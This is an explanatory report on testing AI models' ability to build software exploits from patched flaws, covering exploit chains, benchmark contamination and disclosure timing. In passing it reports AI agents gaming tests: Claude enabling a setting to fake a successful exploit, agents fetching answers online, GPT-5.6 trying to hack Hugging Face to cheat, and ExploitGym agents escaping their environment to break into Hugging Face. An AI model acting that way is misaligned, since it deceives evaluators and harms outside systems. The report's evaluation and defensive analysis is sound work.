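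Two of the three chains depend on flaw B. If B turns out to cause only crashes, one chain is left, and it works in only one version. The nine flaws would have made nine separate tasks for a test like ExploitBench.

The kernel flaw doesn't have to match a particular browser version, because the tester can install version 117 of the browser on any version of Windows that supports it. But if the test is meant to resemble a real user's machine, the browser and the operating system should date from about the same time. Code inside the browser's sandbox must also be able to reach the kernel flaw.

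A large security update is a good place to look for flaws that existed in the same version, because flaws that developers fix together were usually all present in the previous release. Some flaws also survive for years, which makes them more likely to overlap with others. But it can be hard to find out when a flaw first appeared, because the patch shows only when it was fixed. Testers who want flaws fixed after a model's knowledge cutoff also have fewer to choose from.

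#### A complete browser and a real operating system

A standalone script engine has no process sandbox to escape and no privileged browser process to attack. A chain test would therefore need the full browser on an ordinary operating system, with the defences that users have. The grader could hide one secret outside the engine sandbox, another in a file that the logged-in user can read but a renderer can't, and a third in a file that only an administrator can read. The agent would then get credit for each barrier it crossed, just as ExploitBench gives credit for each primitive.

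Setting up such a target correctly isn't easy. When OpenAI tested Astra against a hardened browser, its experts found out only after the first success that the test build lacked some of the mitigations in the public version.

#### Proof that the chain is possible

If an agent fails a task that nobody has solved, the task may be impossible. ExploitGym has this problem with single flaws. Across all the published runs from May, including the longer ones, agents exploited 239 of the 898 flaws, and nobody knows how many of the other 659 are exploitable. The problem is worse for chains, because three flaws that are each exploitable alone might not work together.

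Google's reward programmes are a good source of flaws proven to be exploitable. Submissions to kernelCTF include a working exploit and a detailed explanation, and ExploitGym used some of them, reducing each exploit to a PoC before giving it to the agent. Google runs a similar programme for V8, called v8CTF, which pays $10,000 for the first valid exploit of the latest version, according to the security company Hacktron. Combining the two would cover V8 and the kernel, but neither programme is designed to collect escapes from Chrome's process sandbox. A kernelCTF exploit might not work as an escape either, because Chrome blocks its renderers from using many kernel functions available to ordinary programs.

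Chains from real attacks avoid both difficulties, because the flaws must have existed together and the attackers managed to join them. But there are few such chains, investigators may recover only some of the stages, and a thorough public analysis would reveal much of the answer.

AI developers could also reuse chains their own models have built from zero-days, once the flaws are fixed. Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic fingerprints of several exploits and promised to release the underlying documents after the fixes. Each chain would come with a target it is known to work on, though only a handful of such chains exist.

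### Chains that models have already built

The best evidence that models can chain flaws across security barriers comes from demonstrations, not benchmarks. Each leaves open how much help the model had or how often it failed.

#### The four-flaw browser exploit

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had written a browser exploit that combined four flaws to escape both the renderer's sandbox and the operating system's. They didn't name the browser because its makers had not yet fixed the flaws. These were zero-days, so the model had to find them as well as exploit them. Starting from four patches would make the flaws easier to find, so the exploit is good evidence that the model could also have built a comparable n-day chain.

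How much people helped is less clear. In one passage, the team describes this kind of sandbox escape as the model's autonomous work. In the section on browsers, they say that Mythos Preview found the flaws and built the first primitives by itself, and that they then worked with it to make the exploits more serious. They combined one such exploit with a sandbox escape and a kernel exploit to make a web page that would let the attacker write to the operating system's kernel on any visitor's computer. That is a full chain in the sense used here, but experts helped to assemble it. The post doesn't make clear whether this is the same exploit as the one with four flaws.

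According to the same post, Mythos Preview found many Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them. The team attributes this to the kernel's layered defences. Its successful attacks on Linux all started from an account on the target machine.

#### A Chrome exploit with a person steering

Hacktron's experiment is closer to the n-day case. Soon after the Mythos Preview announcement, one of the company's researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6, a weaker, publicly available model, to build an exploit for the copy of Chrome inside the chat program Discord. Discord was using version 138, which was nine major versions behind. Its main window ran without a process sandbox, so the exploit had to get through only the engine and the engine sandbox.

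The model succeeded after about a week, and opened the computer's calculator to prove that it could start other programs. It used 2.3 billion tokens, which cost $2,283, and the researcher spent about 20 hours on it. The result doesn't include an escape from the process sandbox, although Hacktron calls it a full Chrome exploit chain. According to the technical account, the target was a test copy of Chrome 138. That copy presumably also ran without the sandbox, because a sandboxed renderer couldn't have started the calculator. An attack on Discord itself would also have needed a flaw in Discord's website to deliver the exploit.

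Only the first half of the chain came from a patch. Claude used the published fix for an engine flaw to build a primitive, with no public exploit to copy. For the second half, the researcher chose a sandbox escape that another security researcher had reported and demonstrated, and Claude adapted it.

The researcher's account suggests that they did more than the purely operational work they describe, which was stopping sessions that were going nowhere and suggesting better targets. Claude chose its own flaws at first and tried 27 approaches over 22 sessions, all of which failed. The researcher then picked an engine flaw for it, and later the sandbox escape as well. When Claude got stuck, the researcher had to learn that part of the problem, find Claude's mistake and give it very specific directions. Claude also once turned on a setting that lets web pages start programs and used it to open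 the calculator, which the researcher had to recognise as cheating.

The overlap problem also arose in the experiment. Developers fixed the sandbox escape in autumn 2025, but they fixed the engine flaw only in version 147, in 2026. The engine exploit worked on the researcher's own Chrome, which was waiting for an update, but the full chain needed an older version that still had both flaws, such as the one in Discord.

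Opus 4.6 did poorly without this kind of help. In ExploitGym it exploited two of 185 V8 flaws with the defences off and neither of them with the defences on. The contrast suggests that scores for unaided models understate what a skilled attacker could do with the same model, though the targets and budgets were too different to measure the value of the researcher's 20 hours. The gap matters most for chains, where a person can choose compatible flaws and leave the model to do the slower work on each one.

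#### Astra's browser and kernel exploits

OpenAI's tests of Astra are stronger evidence of what a model can do without such help. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code and builds of a widely used browser, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results but weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

Astra found several zero-days and combined them into an exploit that ran code outside the browser's sandbox. It took 29 hours to succeed against the build that lacked mitigations, then another 12 to adapt the exploit to the official release. According to OpenAI, opening an HTML file in the browser was enough to run the attacker's commands on the machine. In a separate test, Astra found flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to go from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours.

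Together, the two exploits cover every stage from a web page to control of a machine. OpenAI doesn't report joining them, and the operating-system exploit started from an ordinary account, so it may not have worked on the system where the browser exploit ran. Outside testing had weaker results, with Irregular seeing no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets. The two sets of tests may have used different budgets and standards for what counts as hardened.

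These demonstrations are strong evidence that current models can build full chains. They don't give a success rate, because neither company reports how many browsers or kernels its model tried and failed to exploit. An n-day test with several flaws per task could measure that rate. Because the agent would already have the patches, the test could also measure how much of the difficulty lies in joining the exploits.

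## Contamination from public write-ups

A model's score is contaminated if it is higher because the model saw all or part of the answers before or during the test. This is a serious risk with n-days because their patches are public by definition, advisories usually come with them, and researchers often publish a detailed explanation or a working exploit later. None of this exists for a zero-day, so n-day scores are a good proxy for zero-day ability only if the models worked out the exploits themselves.

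### Four things people call contamination

1. The model recalls a published exploit that it saw in training and reproduces it, perhaps with small changes.
2. The model recalls facts about the particular flaw, such as its cause, an input that triggers it, or the fact that somebody has exploited it.
3. The model knows general techniques from past write-ups, such as the usual ways of turning a certain kind of memory error into control, and applies them to a flaw it has never seen.
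4. The model fetches the answer during the test, either online or from files that the testers left within reach.

Recalling an exploit is no evidence that a model could exploit zero-days or newly patched vulnerabilities, because those have no exploit to recall. It does show that the model could help someone attack machines that are years behind on updates, but that person could download the same exploit.

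Recalled facts matter less if the testers supply the patch, because the patch shows the agent where the flaw is, but they can still help a lot. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early after deciding that the flaw was impossible to exploit. A model that remembered somebody exploiting it would have a reason to continue. A model can also recall a different flaw, as OpenAI's Astra did when it got stuck on the V8 flaw it was assigned.

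Learning general techniques from public write-ups doesn't invalidate a model's score. The model can use those techniques on zero-days, just as human experts use what they learn from other people's write-ups.

Escapes from V8's engine sandbox are a harder case because the published methods, which agents used in ExploitGym, look like general techniques but each rely on a particular weakness that the developers may have since fixed. An old build stays vulnerable to escapes published after its release, so a model tested on that build can use methods that weren't public when the build was current. Someone attacking the current version might have to find a new escape.

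If a model looks up the answer, its score is also no longer valid evidence about zero-days. Allowing this is fair if the aim is to measure what an attacker could do with an old flaw, because attackers can search the web too. But the result then measures searching and adapting as well as exploit building, which is why people argued over the 87% that GPT-4 scored in 2024.

### Older and newer kernel flaws

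If memory helps, a model should do better on flaws that were public before its knowledge cutoff than on later ones. Pu and colleagues tested this with their 100 Linux kernel flaws. Both models had a cutoff of 30 September 2024, and neither could use the internet.

| Model | Triggered, of 58 flaws fixed before the cutoff | Triggered, of 42 flaws fixed after it | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
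|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 34 (59%) | 22 (52%) | 6 points | −14 to +26 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 28 (48%) | 19 (45%) | 3 points | −17 to +23 |

Pu and colleagues conclude that success is not sensitive to the cutoff. For the stronger model they report p = 0.55, so if the cutoff made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 55% of the time.

The real gap could still be large. The standard error of a success rate p measured on n flaws is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 6.5 points for the older flaws and 7.7 for the newer ones. The standard error of the difference is √(6.5² + 7.7²), or about 10 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times that far in each direction, so the difference is 6 points, give or take 20. If the true difference were 26 points and memory explained all of it, memory would account for about 15 of the 34 successes on older flaws.

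Settling the question would require a much larger sample. A study would need almost 400 flaws in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 10-point difference. kernelCTF had released only 116 cases in total when Pu and colleagues collected the flaws for their study in November 2025.

The team sorted the flaws by when developers submitted the patch, which may also hide some of the effect, because kernelCTF publishes explanations and exploit code only after a grace period. For some of the 58 older flaws, the models may therefore have seen only the patch in training. The team checked that race conditions and the main types of memory error were about equally common in both groups.

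Other results from the same study make wholesale copying unlikely. A model that remembered a working program would often get it right on the first attempt. Only six of the stronger model's 56 successes came on the first attempt, and three of those six were for flaws fixed after the cutoff. For the weaker model, it was ten of 47, including three for flaws fixed after the cutoff. On average, a success took almost five attempts.

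The models also depended heavily on what the testers gave them. They triggered fewer flaws without the commit messages, and GPT-5.6 produced fewer valid PoCs in CyberBinGym without the patched program. An agent that failed without this material evidently didn't remember the flaw well enough to make up for its absence. But all of this evidence concerns crashes, and a published exploit would save an agent more work at the later stages.

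### Memory in the exploit tests

All of ExploitBench's flaws are public and many have write-ups, so Lee and Brumley directly address whether models could rely on recalling them. They argue that any exploit with an address copied from a write-up will fail because the memory layout changes, and they cite the 429 hard-coded submissions that their grader rejected.

These 429 submissions provide little evidence about memorisation. The models had either guessed the addresses or seen them while testing, and the typical example was an obvious placeholder number. The rule also can't catch a remembered exploit that works out the addresses as it runs, as a reliable exploit has to. Lee and Brumley acknowledge that they haven't ruled out memorisation in every case, but their claim that the grader does not reward it is too strong.

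They also instruct each model to assume that it has no prior knowledge of any flaw and to ignore anything it seems to remember. A model may not be able to follow that instruction, and the same prompt includes the flaw's identifier, which could trigger recall. They could easily have tested for this by rerunning some tasks without the identifier.

The transcripts are more informative. In the reliable runs that built primitives inside the engine sandbox, the agents read the patch, worked out which assumption the old code had broken, and built primitives around it. Lee and Brumley saw the agents use general techniques but did not see them reproduce known PoCs. The transcripts can't rule out contamination, though, because a model may use memorized material without that appearing in its transcript.

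Flaws with no published exploit are a better test. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, ExploitBench includes some with neither a public exploit nor a public bug report. Lee said that Mythos Preview reproduced one flaw that human researchers had failed to crack for over a year. Bugcrowd cites the same flaw, which has no public exploit, as evidence that the model was not just relying on memory. For another flaw, the model built the first exploit for the type of processor found in most PCs, which the people who reported the flaw had not managed to do.

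So Mythos Preview can exploit at least some V8 flaws without having seen an answer. This doesn't show how many of its 18 successes depended on memory, particularly since nine came from the historical group, which presumably includes some of the best-documented flaws. Comparing its success rates on flaws with and without public exploits would help, but Lee and Brumley don't report those rates.

Wijayadi and colleagues saw no sign that agents had memorised specific flaws in the CyberBinGym runs they inspected. The agents worked only from compiled programs with the names stripped out, which makes it harder to match the code to something seen in training. But the flaws come from public collections, and the team did not test separately for memorisation.

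In ExploitGym, a model judge is supposed to reject any attempt that reproduces a known public exploit. It isn't clear how well the judge does this. Wang and colleagues compared their judges with human experts only on whether they could tell which flaw an exploit used. A judge also can't recognise a copy without information about the original.

The team argues that contamination is less of a concern because most of the flaws have no widely available solution. The exceptions are the flaws from kernelCTF, a Google programme that provides exploits and detailed explanations. Even so, the best model in the original test exploited only 22 of ExploitGym's 193 Linux flaws. If models could easily replay published kernel exploits, they should have exploited more of them.

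Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored far lower when OpenAI replaced ExploitBench with newer V8 flaws. Some of this drop may have occurred because the models could no longer rely on memorized material. But the new set also included official Chrome releases and flaws that nobody had shown to be exploitable, so the drop can't be used to measure contamination.

### A warning from software repair

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about tests in which agents repair flaws. On SEC-bench, an older set of 300 repair tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex passed 97.3%. The flaws and the developers' fixes are public, so the agent may have remembered the fixes.

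To look for this, the team built a similarity score for pairs of patches that compares the changed code and the surrounding logic but ignores comments and the wording of error messages. They counted a patch as memorised if it scored above 0.75 against the developers' own fix. About 11% of patches passed this threshold when three models were given only the faulty code and its immediate surroundings, and 25% did when the same models worked as agents with the whole project.

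Shen and colleagues suggest that the extra context helps a model recall the fix. A simpler explanation is that agents with more information write better fixes, and good fixes for the same flaw tend to look alike. In the team's example, the agent added the same bounds check in the same place as the developers, which two competent programmers could easily do independently. Applying the measure to flaws fixed after the models' training cutoffs would show how often fixes match when the models couldn't have memorized them.

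Even if the measure is right, memory doesn't explain most of the 97.3% pass rate. The measure flagged 22% of the patches by GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. If the agent would have failed all of those tasks without its memory, it would still have passed about 75%.

To prevent recall, PatchBench moved old flaws into newer versions of the same programs and rewrote the surrounding code so that the original fix no longer applied. On these 213 tasks, the same agent stopped the supplied PoC from crashing the program 97.2% of the time, almost exactly its SEC-bench score. It solved 59.2% under stricter grading, which also tested related inputs and checked that the program still worked properly. The lower score therefore comes from the stricter grading, not from the agent being unable to recall the original fixes.

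Memory may still have contributed to the SEC-bench score. An agent can often stop one crash with a superficial check near where the program fails, so the simple test may be too easy to show the effect of losing that memory. The strict grader's results would be more informative if the team also ran it on the unaltered versions of the same flaws.

The warning also applies less to the n-day tests described here. A model could easily have seen a developer's fix in training, since the fix is in the project's public history, but many flaws never get a public exploit. When the tester supplies the patch, remembering it gives the agent no extra information.

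### Answers found during a test

Agents often look up answers. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, examined runs on SWE-bench Pro, a test of general software repair. In 63% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 solved, it had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor restricted internet access and hid the project's history, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

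An agent that looks up an answer could often have solved the task without it. Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points under the restrictions. If the restrictions affected only those tasks, it could still solve about three-quarters of them. The share of successes that are contaminated can therefore be much larger than the amount by which contamination raises the score.

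Cursor's study concerns ordinary coding, and exploits may be harder to find online than fixes, but the problem isn't limited to repair tests. Terminal-Bench tests command-line work, and its *Leaderboard Integrity Update* reports that finding solutions on the internet is the most common loophole. The organisers now give such attempts no credit and require a full record of every successful run. According to *Ten thousand cyber labs for training and eval*, a post on the forum LessWrong, GPT-5.6 tried to cheat on a security benchmark by hacking the website Hugging Face.

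### Remedies and what they cost

No single remedy deals with every kind of contamination:

| Remedy | Recalled exploits | Recalled facts about the flaw | Fetched answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws newer than the cutoff | Prevents | Prevents | No effect |
| Flaws without a public exploit | Prevents | No effect | Reduces |
| Recompiled programs | Reduces | Little effect | Little effect |
| Altered source code | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
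| No internet | No effect | No effect | Prevents, if no answers are in the test files |
| Private test set | Little effect | Little effect | Reduces |

Testing on flaws newer than the model's training cutoff is the best way to keep it from relying on memorized write-ups, but there are few such flaws. OpenAI's replacement set contains only 20. A success rate of 40% on 20 flaws has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points in either direction. Recent flaws are also less likely to have a proven exploit, so when an agent fails, the task may have been impossible.

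That problem is worse if testers deliberately choose flaws without public exploits. Some have none because nobody tried to write one, and others because people tried and failed. Testers also can't rule out an exploit on an obscure website. A careful study of a single case can still be useful. For example, Hacktron's *I let Claude Opus to write me a Chrome exploit* covers an engine flaw reported in March 2026.

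#### Changing the program

Recompiling a program changes its layout, which breaks any copied exploit that depends on exact addresses. But the flaw's logic stays the same, so an agent that remembers how to trigger the flaw can still do so. Wijayadi and colleagues suggest disguising the compiled code as well, but note that this would make the reverse engineering harder. A lower score could then mean either that the agent relied less on memorized material or that the task was harder.

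Altering the source code is more thorough but takes more work. Shen and colleagues renamed variables, restructured loops and reordered code, then fixed by hand whatever broke. Such changes could also make a flaw easier or harder to exploit, because exploits depend heavily on how a program arranges its data. Renaming alone would have no effect in a test like CyberBinGym, where the agent sees only compiled code without names.

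Running the same agent on the original and altered versions of each flaw would test memory much better than comparing older flaws with newer ones, because differences in difficulty between flaws would largely cancel out. When Pu and colleagues repeated their test, their stronger model's results changed on 18 of the 100 flaws. With that much variation, comparing both versions of the 58 older flaws would have a margin of error of about 11 points, instead of 20. None of the exploit tests described here includes such a comparison.

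#### Cutting off the internet

Keeping the agent offline is the simplest remedy, and testers should do it whenever they want to measure exploit building. It makes the test less realistic, since a real attacker can look things up. It is also easy to leave gaps. CyberBinGym's agents, for example, can use the official Ubuntu and Debian package archives, which also hold the source code of many open-source programs, so an agent could in principle download some of what the test withholds. The team's reviews of the runs are a safeguard against this.

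Generality Labs' version of Lee and Brumley's test avoids the problem by disabling all networking in the test environment, so the testers must install every tool in advance. They also have to check the files they supply, since a project's history may contain the fix or a regression test that the agent isn't supposed to have.

#### Private sets

A private test set protects less against contamination in this field than in most others. The testers can hide their grader and their own exploits, but the flaw and its patch are public by the definition of an n-day. To keep everything secret, the testers would have to write the flaws themselves. The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US military research agency DARPA, used 63 handmade flaws, but Shen and colleagues consider this too expensive at scale. Handmade flaws may also differ from those that programmers introduce by accident. Outsiders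 also can't check a private test, so they have to trust whoever runs it.

### Which flaws were newer than the models?

Only one of the main exploit tests clearly states that all its flaws were newer than every tested model's cutoff:

| Test | Age of the flaws | Newer than every tested model's cutoff? |
|---|---|---|
| Windows test by Anthropic | Fixed in January and February 2026 | Yes, all 21 |
| Pu and colleagues' kernel test | Disclosed from 2023 to 2025 | 42 of 100 |
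| ExploitBench | Almost all from 2024 or later | Not stated |
| ExploitGym | V8 reports filed after 2024, with no date limit given for the rest | Stated for one flaw and one model |
| CyberBinGym | Past flaws from public collections | Not stated |

The one ExploitGym case is the compiler flaw that GPT-5.4 turned into code execution with the defences off. An automated tool had reported the flaw in October 2025, after the model's training cutoff.

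The Firefox patches Anthropic used were about as recent as the Windows ones, so the models probably had not seen them in training either. A small doubt remains because Claude had helped find flaws that Mozilla fixed in the same release, and Anthropic would have known about those flaws before the public did.

Mythos Preview exploited eight of the 21 Windows flaws. This shows that models can do more than repeat exploits they have seen, and it supports the proxy argument better than a higher score on older flaws would. It doesn't show how much memorization contributed to the scores on the larger tests.

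### Why a fresh test expires

Whether a flaw is new depends on the model being tested. The V8 flaws that OpenAI collected became public between June and August 2026. Training data that runs to the end of 2026 could include their patches, advisories and regression tests, and any write-ups published by then. Testers therefore need new flaws for each new generation of models, even if nobody leaks anything from the test.

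This also distorts comparisons between models. A newer model's training data may include more about the flaws than an older model's, so some of its apparent improvement could come from memory. Pu and colleagues avoided this problem because their two models had the same cutoff. ExploitBench compares nine models from six companies, and their cutoffs presumably differ. A fair comparison needs flaws newer than the latest cutoff.

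Publishing a test shortens the time it remains useful. Lee and Brumley released ExploitBench's environments so that others could check and reuse their work, along with the transcripts of the public models, which contain partial solutions. Someone has since posted what they describe as complete answers to all 41 tasks (shirman, *ExploitBench Complete Answers*). They warn that showing the answers to a model would invalidate its results, but the warning works only if developers notice the page and keep it out of their training data.

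Developers may also train models on the tasks themselves. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a grader rewards successful attempts. Lee and Brumley designed their grader with this use in mind and do not reserve any flaws for testing. Bugcrowd sells training environments built from real flaws and exploits. If a developer trained a model on a flaw that later appeared in a test, the model could have learned the solution without reading a write-up. The stated knowledge cutoff might not reveal this, because developers can add such tasks after they have collected the training text. To rule it out, developers would have to disclose which flaws they trained on.

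*Ten thousand cyber labs for training and eval* argues for continually replacing the flaws because security benchmarks become contaminated quickly. Some of this work is easy to automate. Lee and Brumley's software takes a flaw's identifier, finds the versions before and after the fix, and builds a test environment of about 80 gigabytes. But the checks for primitives work only for V8, and a program can't easily determine whether a new flaw is exploitable.

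Replacing older flaws with newer ones also makes scores harder to compare over time, because the new flaws may be harder. Testers can run the same older model on both sets to estimate the difference in difficulty, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol. But if that model had memorized some of the older flaws, the new set will look harder than it is.

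## How much safer patched bugs are as test material

To avoid contamination, testers need recent flaws, but exploits for recent flaws are also the most useful to attackers. The safety case for using n-days has three premises:

1. The flaw is already public, so the test creates no new secret.
2. A fix exists, so the testers have nothing to disclose and nobody has to race to repair the software.
3. The testers can share their results, and other people can repeat the test.

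**Conclusion:** n-days are much safer test material than zero-days.

Zero-days have none of these advantages. When Mythos Preview built its browser exploit from four flaws, users had no fix to install. The team had to report the flaws and wait, and it couldn't name the browser in the meantime, so outsiders couldn't check the result. Tests on patched flaws avoid most, but not all, of these problems.

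### New exploits for old flaws

A successful test produces a working exploit, often for a flaw that had no published one, as with some of the V8 flaws Mythos Preview exploited.

Preparing the tasks can also create new attack material. Wang and colleagues took some of ExploitGym's flaws from a public database that didn't include inputs to trigger them, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write these inputs (PoCs) and then checked them by hand. Their statement that all the benchmark's data comes from public sources is therefore not quite right.

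They also write that they included only flaws already fixed in the original project's code, and that this ensures the collection poses no immediate risk. But the patch gap begins with that fix and can last for months on Linux systems. Edge, other browsers and Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, also use V8, and each has to adopt the fix separately. Programs that contain their own copy of Chrome, such as Discord, can also fall far behind.

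The danger lasts longest for owners of devices that rarely get updates. Xiao and colleagues mention industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances. Some of these have fixed maintenance periods, some can get new software only from the manufacturer, and some have to keep running. If a device never gets the fix, an n-day is as dangerous to its owner as a zero-day, however long the testers wait. Exploits for the Linux kernel or common open-source libraries matter more to these owners than browser exploits, because many such devices contain that software.

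Most exploits from these tests would need more work before an attacker could use them. An ExploitBench exploit only has to work on one exact build of V8, and it ends by harmlessly renaming part of the running program. Lee and Brumley point out that a real attacker would also need a useful payload, a way to avoid detection and a way to keep control afterwards, and might not know which version the target was running. The attacker would usually have to escape the process sandbox too. Anthropic's Windows exploits are closer to usable attacks because they take full control of a complete operating system.

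The harm from a leaked exploit also depends on whether attackers could have made it themselves. If they can freely use an equally capable model, they can rebuild the exploit from the patch for a few thousand dollars, so the leak saves them little. The leak is more harmful if only approved users have access to the model, because attackers might then be unable to make the exploit themselves.

Safeguards can have the same effect as restricted access. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default filters on, it produced no exploits, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before it used any tools. They used only the default prompt, so a determined attacker might do better. Capability tests are designed to produce exploits from the strongest models with their safeguards off, and these are the exploits that most need protecting.

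### Agents that find other flaws

Testers don't need to disclose the assigned flaw, but agents sometimes use a different one. When ExploitGym agents did this, they had usually come across a more powerful flaw nearby, for instance in code with weaker input checks. Less often, an agent decided that the assigned flaw couldn't be exploited and searched for a new one by reading the source code or fuzzing the program.

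The tests use old versions, so developers may have already fixed many of these other flaws. If one of them still exists in the current version and the developers don't know about it, the testers have a zero-day. OpenAI's Astra found two during a test on known Chrome flaws.

Testers therefore need a way to recognise new flaws. They can start by running each exploit on the latest version of the software. If it still works, they need to report the flaw unless the developers already know about it. If it fails, the flaw may still be there, so they have to find out why the exploit failed.

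Lee and Brumley say they confirmed, to the best of their ability, that the models had produced no new zero-days, but they don't explain how they checked. The check matters because they published all the transcripts from the eight publicly available models, about 2,100 runs in total. If one of those transcripts contained an unrecognised zero-day, publishing it would have revealed the flaw to attackers before V8's developers knew about it.

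Wang and colleagues promise to report any new flaws and to withhold the related material until a patch is available or the standard 90-day disclosure period has passed. Under that promise, they could publish on the day the patch comes out, when hardly anyone has installed it, so waiting longer after the patch would be safer.

Using n-days still greatly reduces the work of disclosure. Every success in a zero-day test gives the testers a flaw to report, but most successes in an n-day test involve flaws that are already known. Testers have to report only the exceptions, though they may not notice them all.

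### Agents that leave the test

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models running ExploitGym had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Using patched flaws does nothing to prevent this, because the danger comes from what the agent can do, not from the flaws in the test. Testers also tend to switch off a model's safeguards to measure its full ability, so the agent may be more dangerous during a test than in normal use. Patched flaws may even add to the danger in one way, because somebody may already have written an exploit, which gives the agent a reason to look for it outside the test.

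Lee and Brumley ran their test environments on a separate computer system to limit unintended consequences. Such separation is necessary, but testers should also assume that the agent can attack the software confining it, since attacking software is the skill they are measuring.

### What the teams release

Tests on patched flaws are easier to repeat. A program built today may differ from one built a year ago from the same source code, because the components it depends on have changed. An exploit that worked on the old build may then fail on the new one. To prevent this, Lee and Brumley locked the version of every component they identified as a possible source of change, so other researchers can test new models on the same software. A flaw stops being a zero-day once the software's developers know about it, so researchers could preserve a zero-day test only by keeping the flaw from them,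 which would leave users exposed.

Sharing the evidence is harder. Outsiders can check a result most thoroughly if they have the exploit and the full transcript, but these are also the most useful materials for an attacker. The teams have made different choices:

| Test | What the team shares | What it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Code, test environments and the public models' transcripts | Mythos Preview's transcripts |
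| ExploitGym | Test environments with PoCs and descriptions | Material on any new flaws, until a patch exists or 90 days have passed |
| Firefox and Windows tests by Anthropic | Methods and results | Exploits and transcripts |
| OpenAI's recent Chrome flaws | Scores for its own models | The test set |

Lee and Brumley say their aim is rigorous and transparent measurement. They also expect the test to help defenders judge how serious a bug report is and which patches are most urgent. Wang and colleagues want to support defensive research and provide evidence for claims about the risks of AI.

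ExploitBench's policy is to release transcripts from public models and withhold the rest, regardless of what they contain. This kept nearly all the complete exploits private, because almost all of them came from Mythos Preview, which was not public. GPT-6 Astra is public and has since reached code execution in all 41 tasks, so the same policy would now release a working exploit for every task. A better policy would be based on the contents of each transcript and how many people still run the vulnerable software.

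Withholding Mythos Preview's transcripts also makes its result harder for outsiders to check. They could rerun the test on public models, but they couldn't repeat the most important result because they had no access to Mythos Preview. Private checking, which Anthropic says the benchmark's creators did, is a reasonable compromise, but everyone else has to trust the checkers.

Once the test environments are public, the original team also loses control over the answers. A user called shirman has posted what they describe as complete answers and asks readers to use them only for authorised work, but this will not stop an attacker. The same user's *Independent ExploitBench Results* offers full transcripts "where releasable" but doesn't explain how shirman decides which ones qualify.

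### How long to delay an exploit

Google had to decide when to publish exploits from its reward programmes well before AI agents could write them. When it launched kernelCTF, Google (2023) said it would ask researchers to publish their exploit code to make the programme more transparent and give the community faster feedback.

The programme's rules recommend publishing an exploit 30 days after the flaw is disclosed, to give the industry time to install patches. Researchers may publish sooner, but they gain no money by doing so, because Google will not process a submission until the exploit is public and the 30 days have passed. If they wait longer than 30 days, they get paid later. Google shares limited details of the flaw earlier, so defenders can learn about it before the exploit appears.

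V8CTF, the equivalent programme for V8, also accepts exploits for known flaws. Google (2023) said it wanted to learn about exploitation techniques and see how new mitigations perform against real exploits. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Bug Bounty Program Expands to Chrome V8, Google Cloud*, researchers first submit proof of success and a fingerprint of the exploit file, then attach the exploit and a short explanation to a report in Google's bug tracker. The listed steps include no waiting period, but Google can keep a bug report private, so attaching an exploit doesn't necessarily publish it.

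For the AI tests, 30 days works better as a minimum than as a standard. It suits software that updates itself within days or weeks, but it would leave many Linux-based systems exposed.

### Safety against freshness

For its Firefox test, Anthropic used only flaws whose fixes had been public for at least 90 days. The 90 days start when the fix appears in Mozilla's source code, which is before users can install it. With the study's median patch gap of 19 days, users would have had the repaired version for 71 days when the flaw became eligible. That margin is comfortable for a browser that updates itself, but on a Linux system that takes half a year to adopt a fix, the 90 days would end before users received it.

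The wait takes up three months when the flaw would have made the best test material. The timeline below follows a typical flaw fixed in Firefox 148, but the newer model and its dates are invented.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 February 2026 | The fix appears in Mozilla's public code |
| 24 February 2026 | Firefox 148 brings the fix to users |
| 31 March 2026 | The newer model's training data ends, so it may include the fix |
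| 6 May 2026 | The 90 days end and testers can use the flaw |
| 1 September 2026 | The newer model comes out |

Testers have just under four months, from 6 May to 1 September, in which the flaw meets the safety rule and is newer than the latest model's knowledge cutoff. Without the wait, they would have had almost seven months. After 1 September, they can still use the flaw to test older models, but they can't be sure the newest one hasn't seen the fix or a write-up.

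How long testers can use the flaw depends on how quickly developers release new models. If the newer model came out on 1 June, testers would have only 26 days. If it came out before 6 May, the flaw would already predate the latest model's cutoff when it became eligible. A one-year wait would protect more people, but the flaw would not become eligible until February 2027, five months after the newer model's release.

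The wait also leaves testers with fewer flaws to choose from. When Xiao and colleagues published their study on 8 June 2026, the rule excluded any flaw whose fix had become public after 10 March. A 90-day wait from disclosure would have made the August flaws in OpenAI's replacement for ExploitBench ineligible until at least 30 October.

#### Testing early and publishing late

Testers can avoid much of this conflict by running the test early and delaying only the publication. An exploit on an isolated computer endangers people in the patch gap only if it gets out. A team could test a model on the day a patch appears, when the model has never seen the flaw, and keep the exploit private until users have had time to install the patch.

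The team can immediately publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the exploit file, which is a short code calculated from the file, and release the exploit later. The fingerprint doesn't reveal what is in the file, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same fingerprint. When the team releases the exploit, anyone can confirm that it matches the fingerprint and test whether it works.

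kernelCTF already uses this method for flaws that don't have a patch yet. The researcher sends Google proof of success and the fingerprint, reports the flaw to the kernel's developers within seven days, and gives Google the details only after the patch is out. Anthropic has also published fingerprints for exploits that Mythos Preview built from zero-days.

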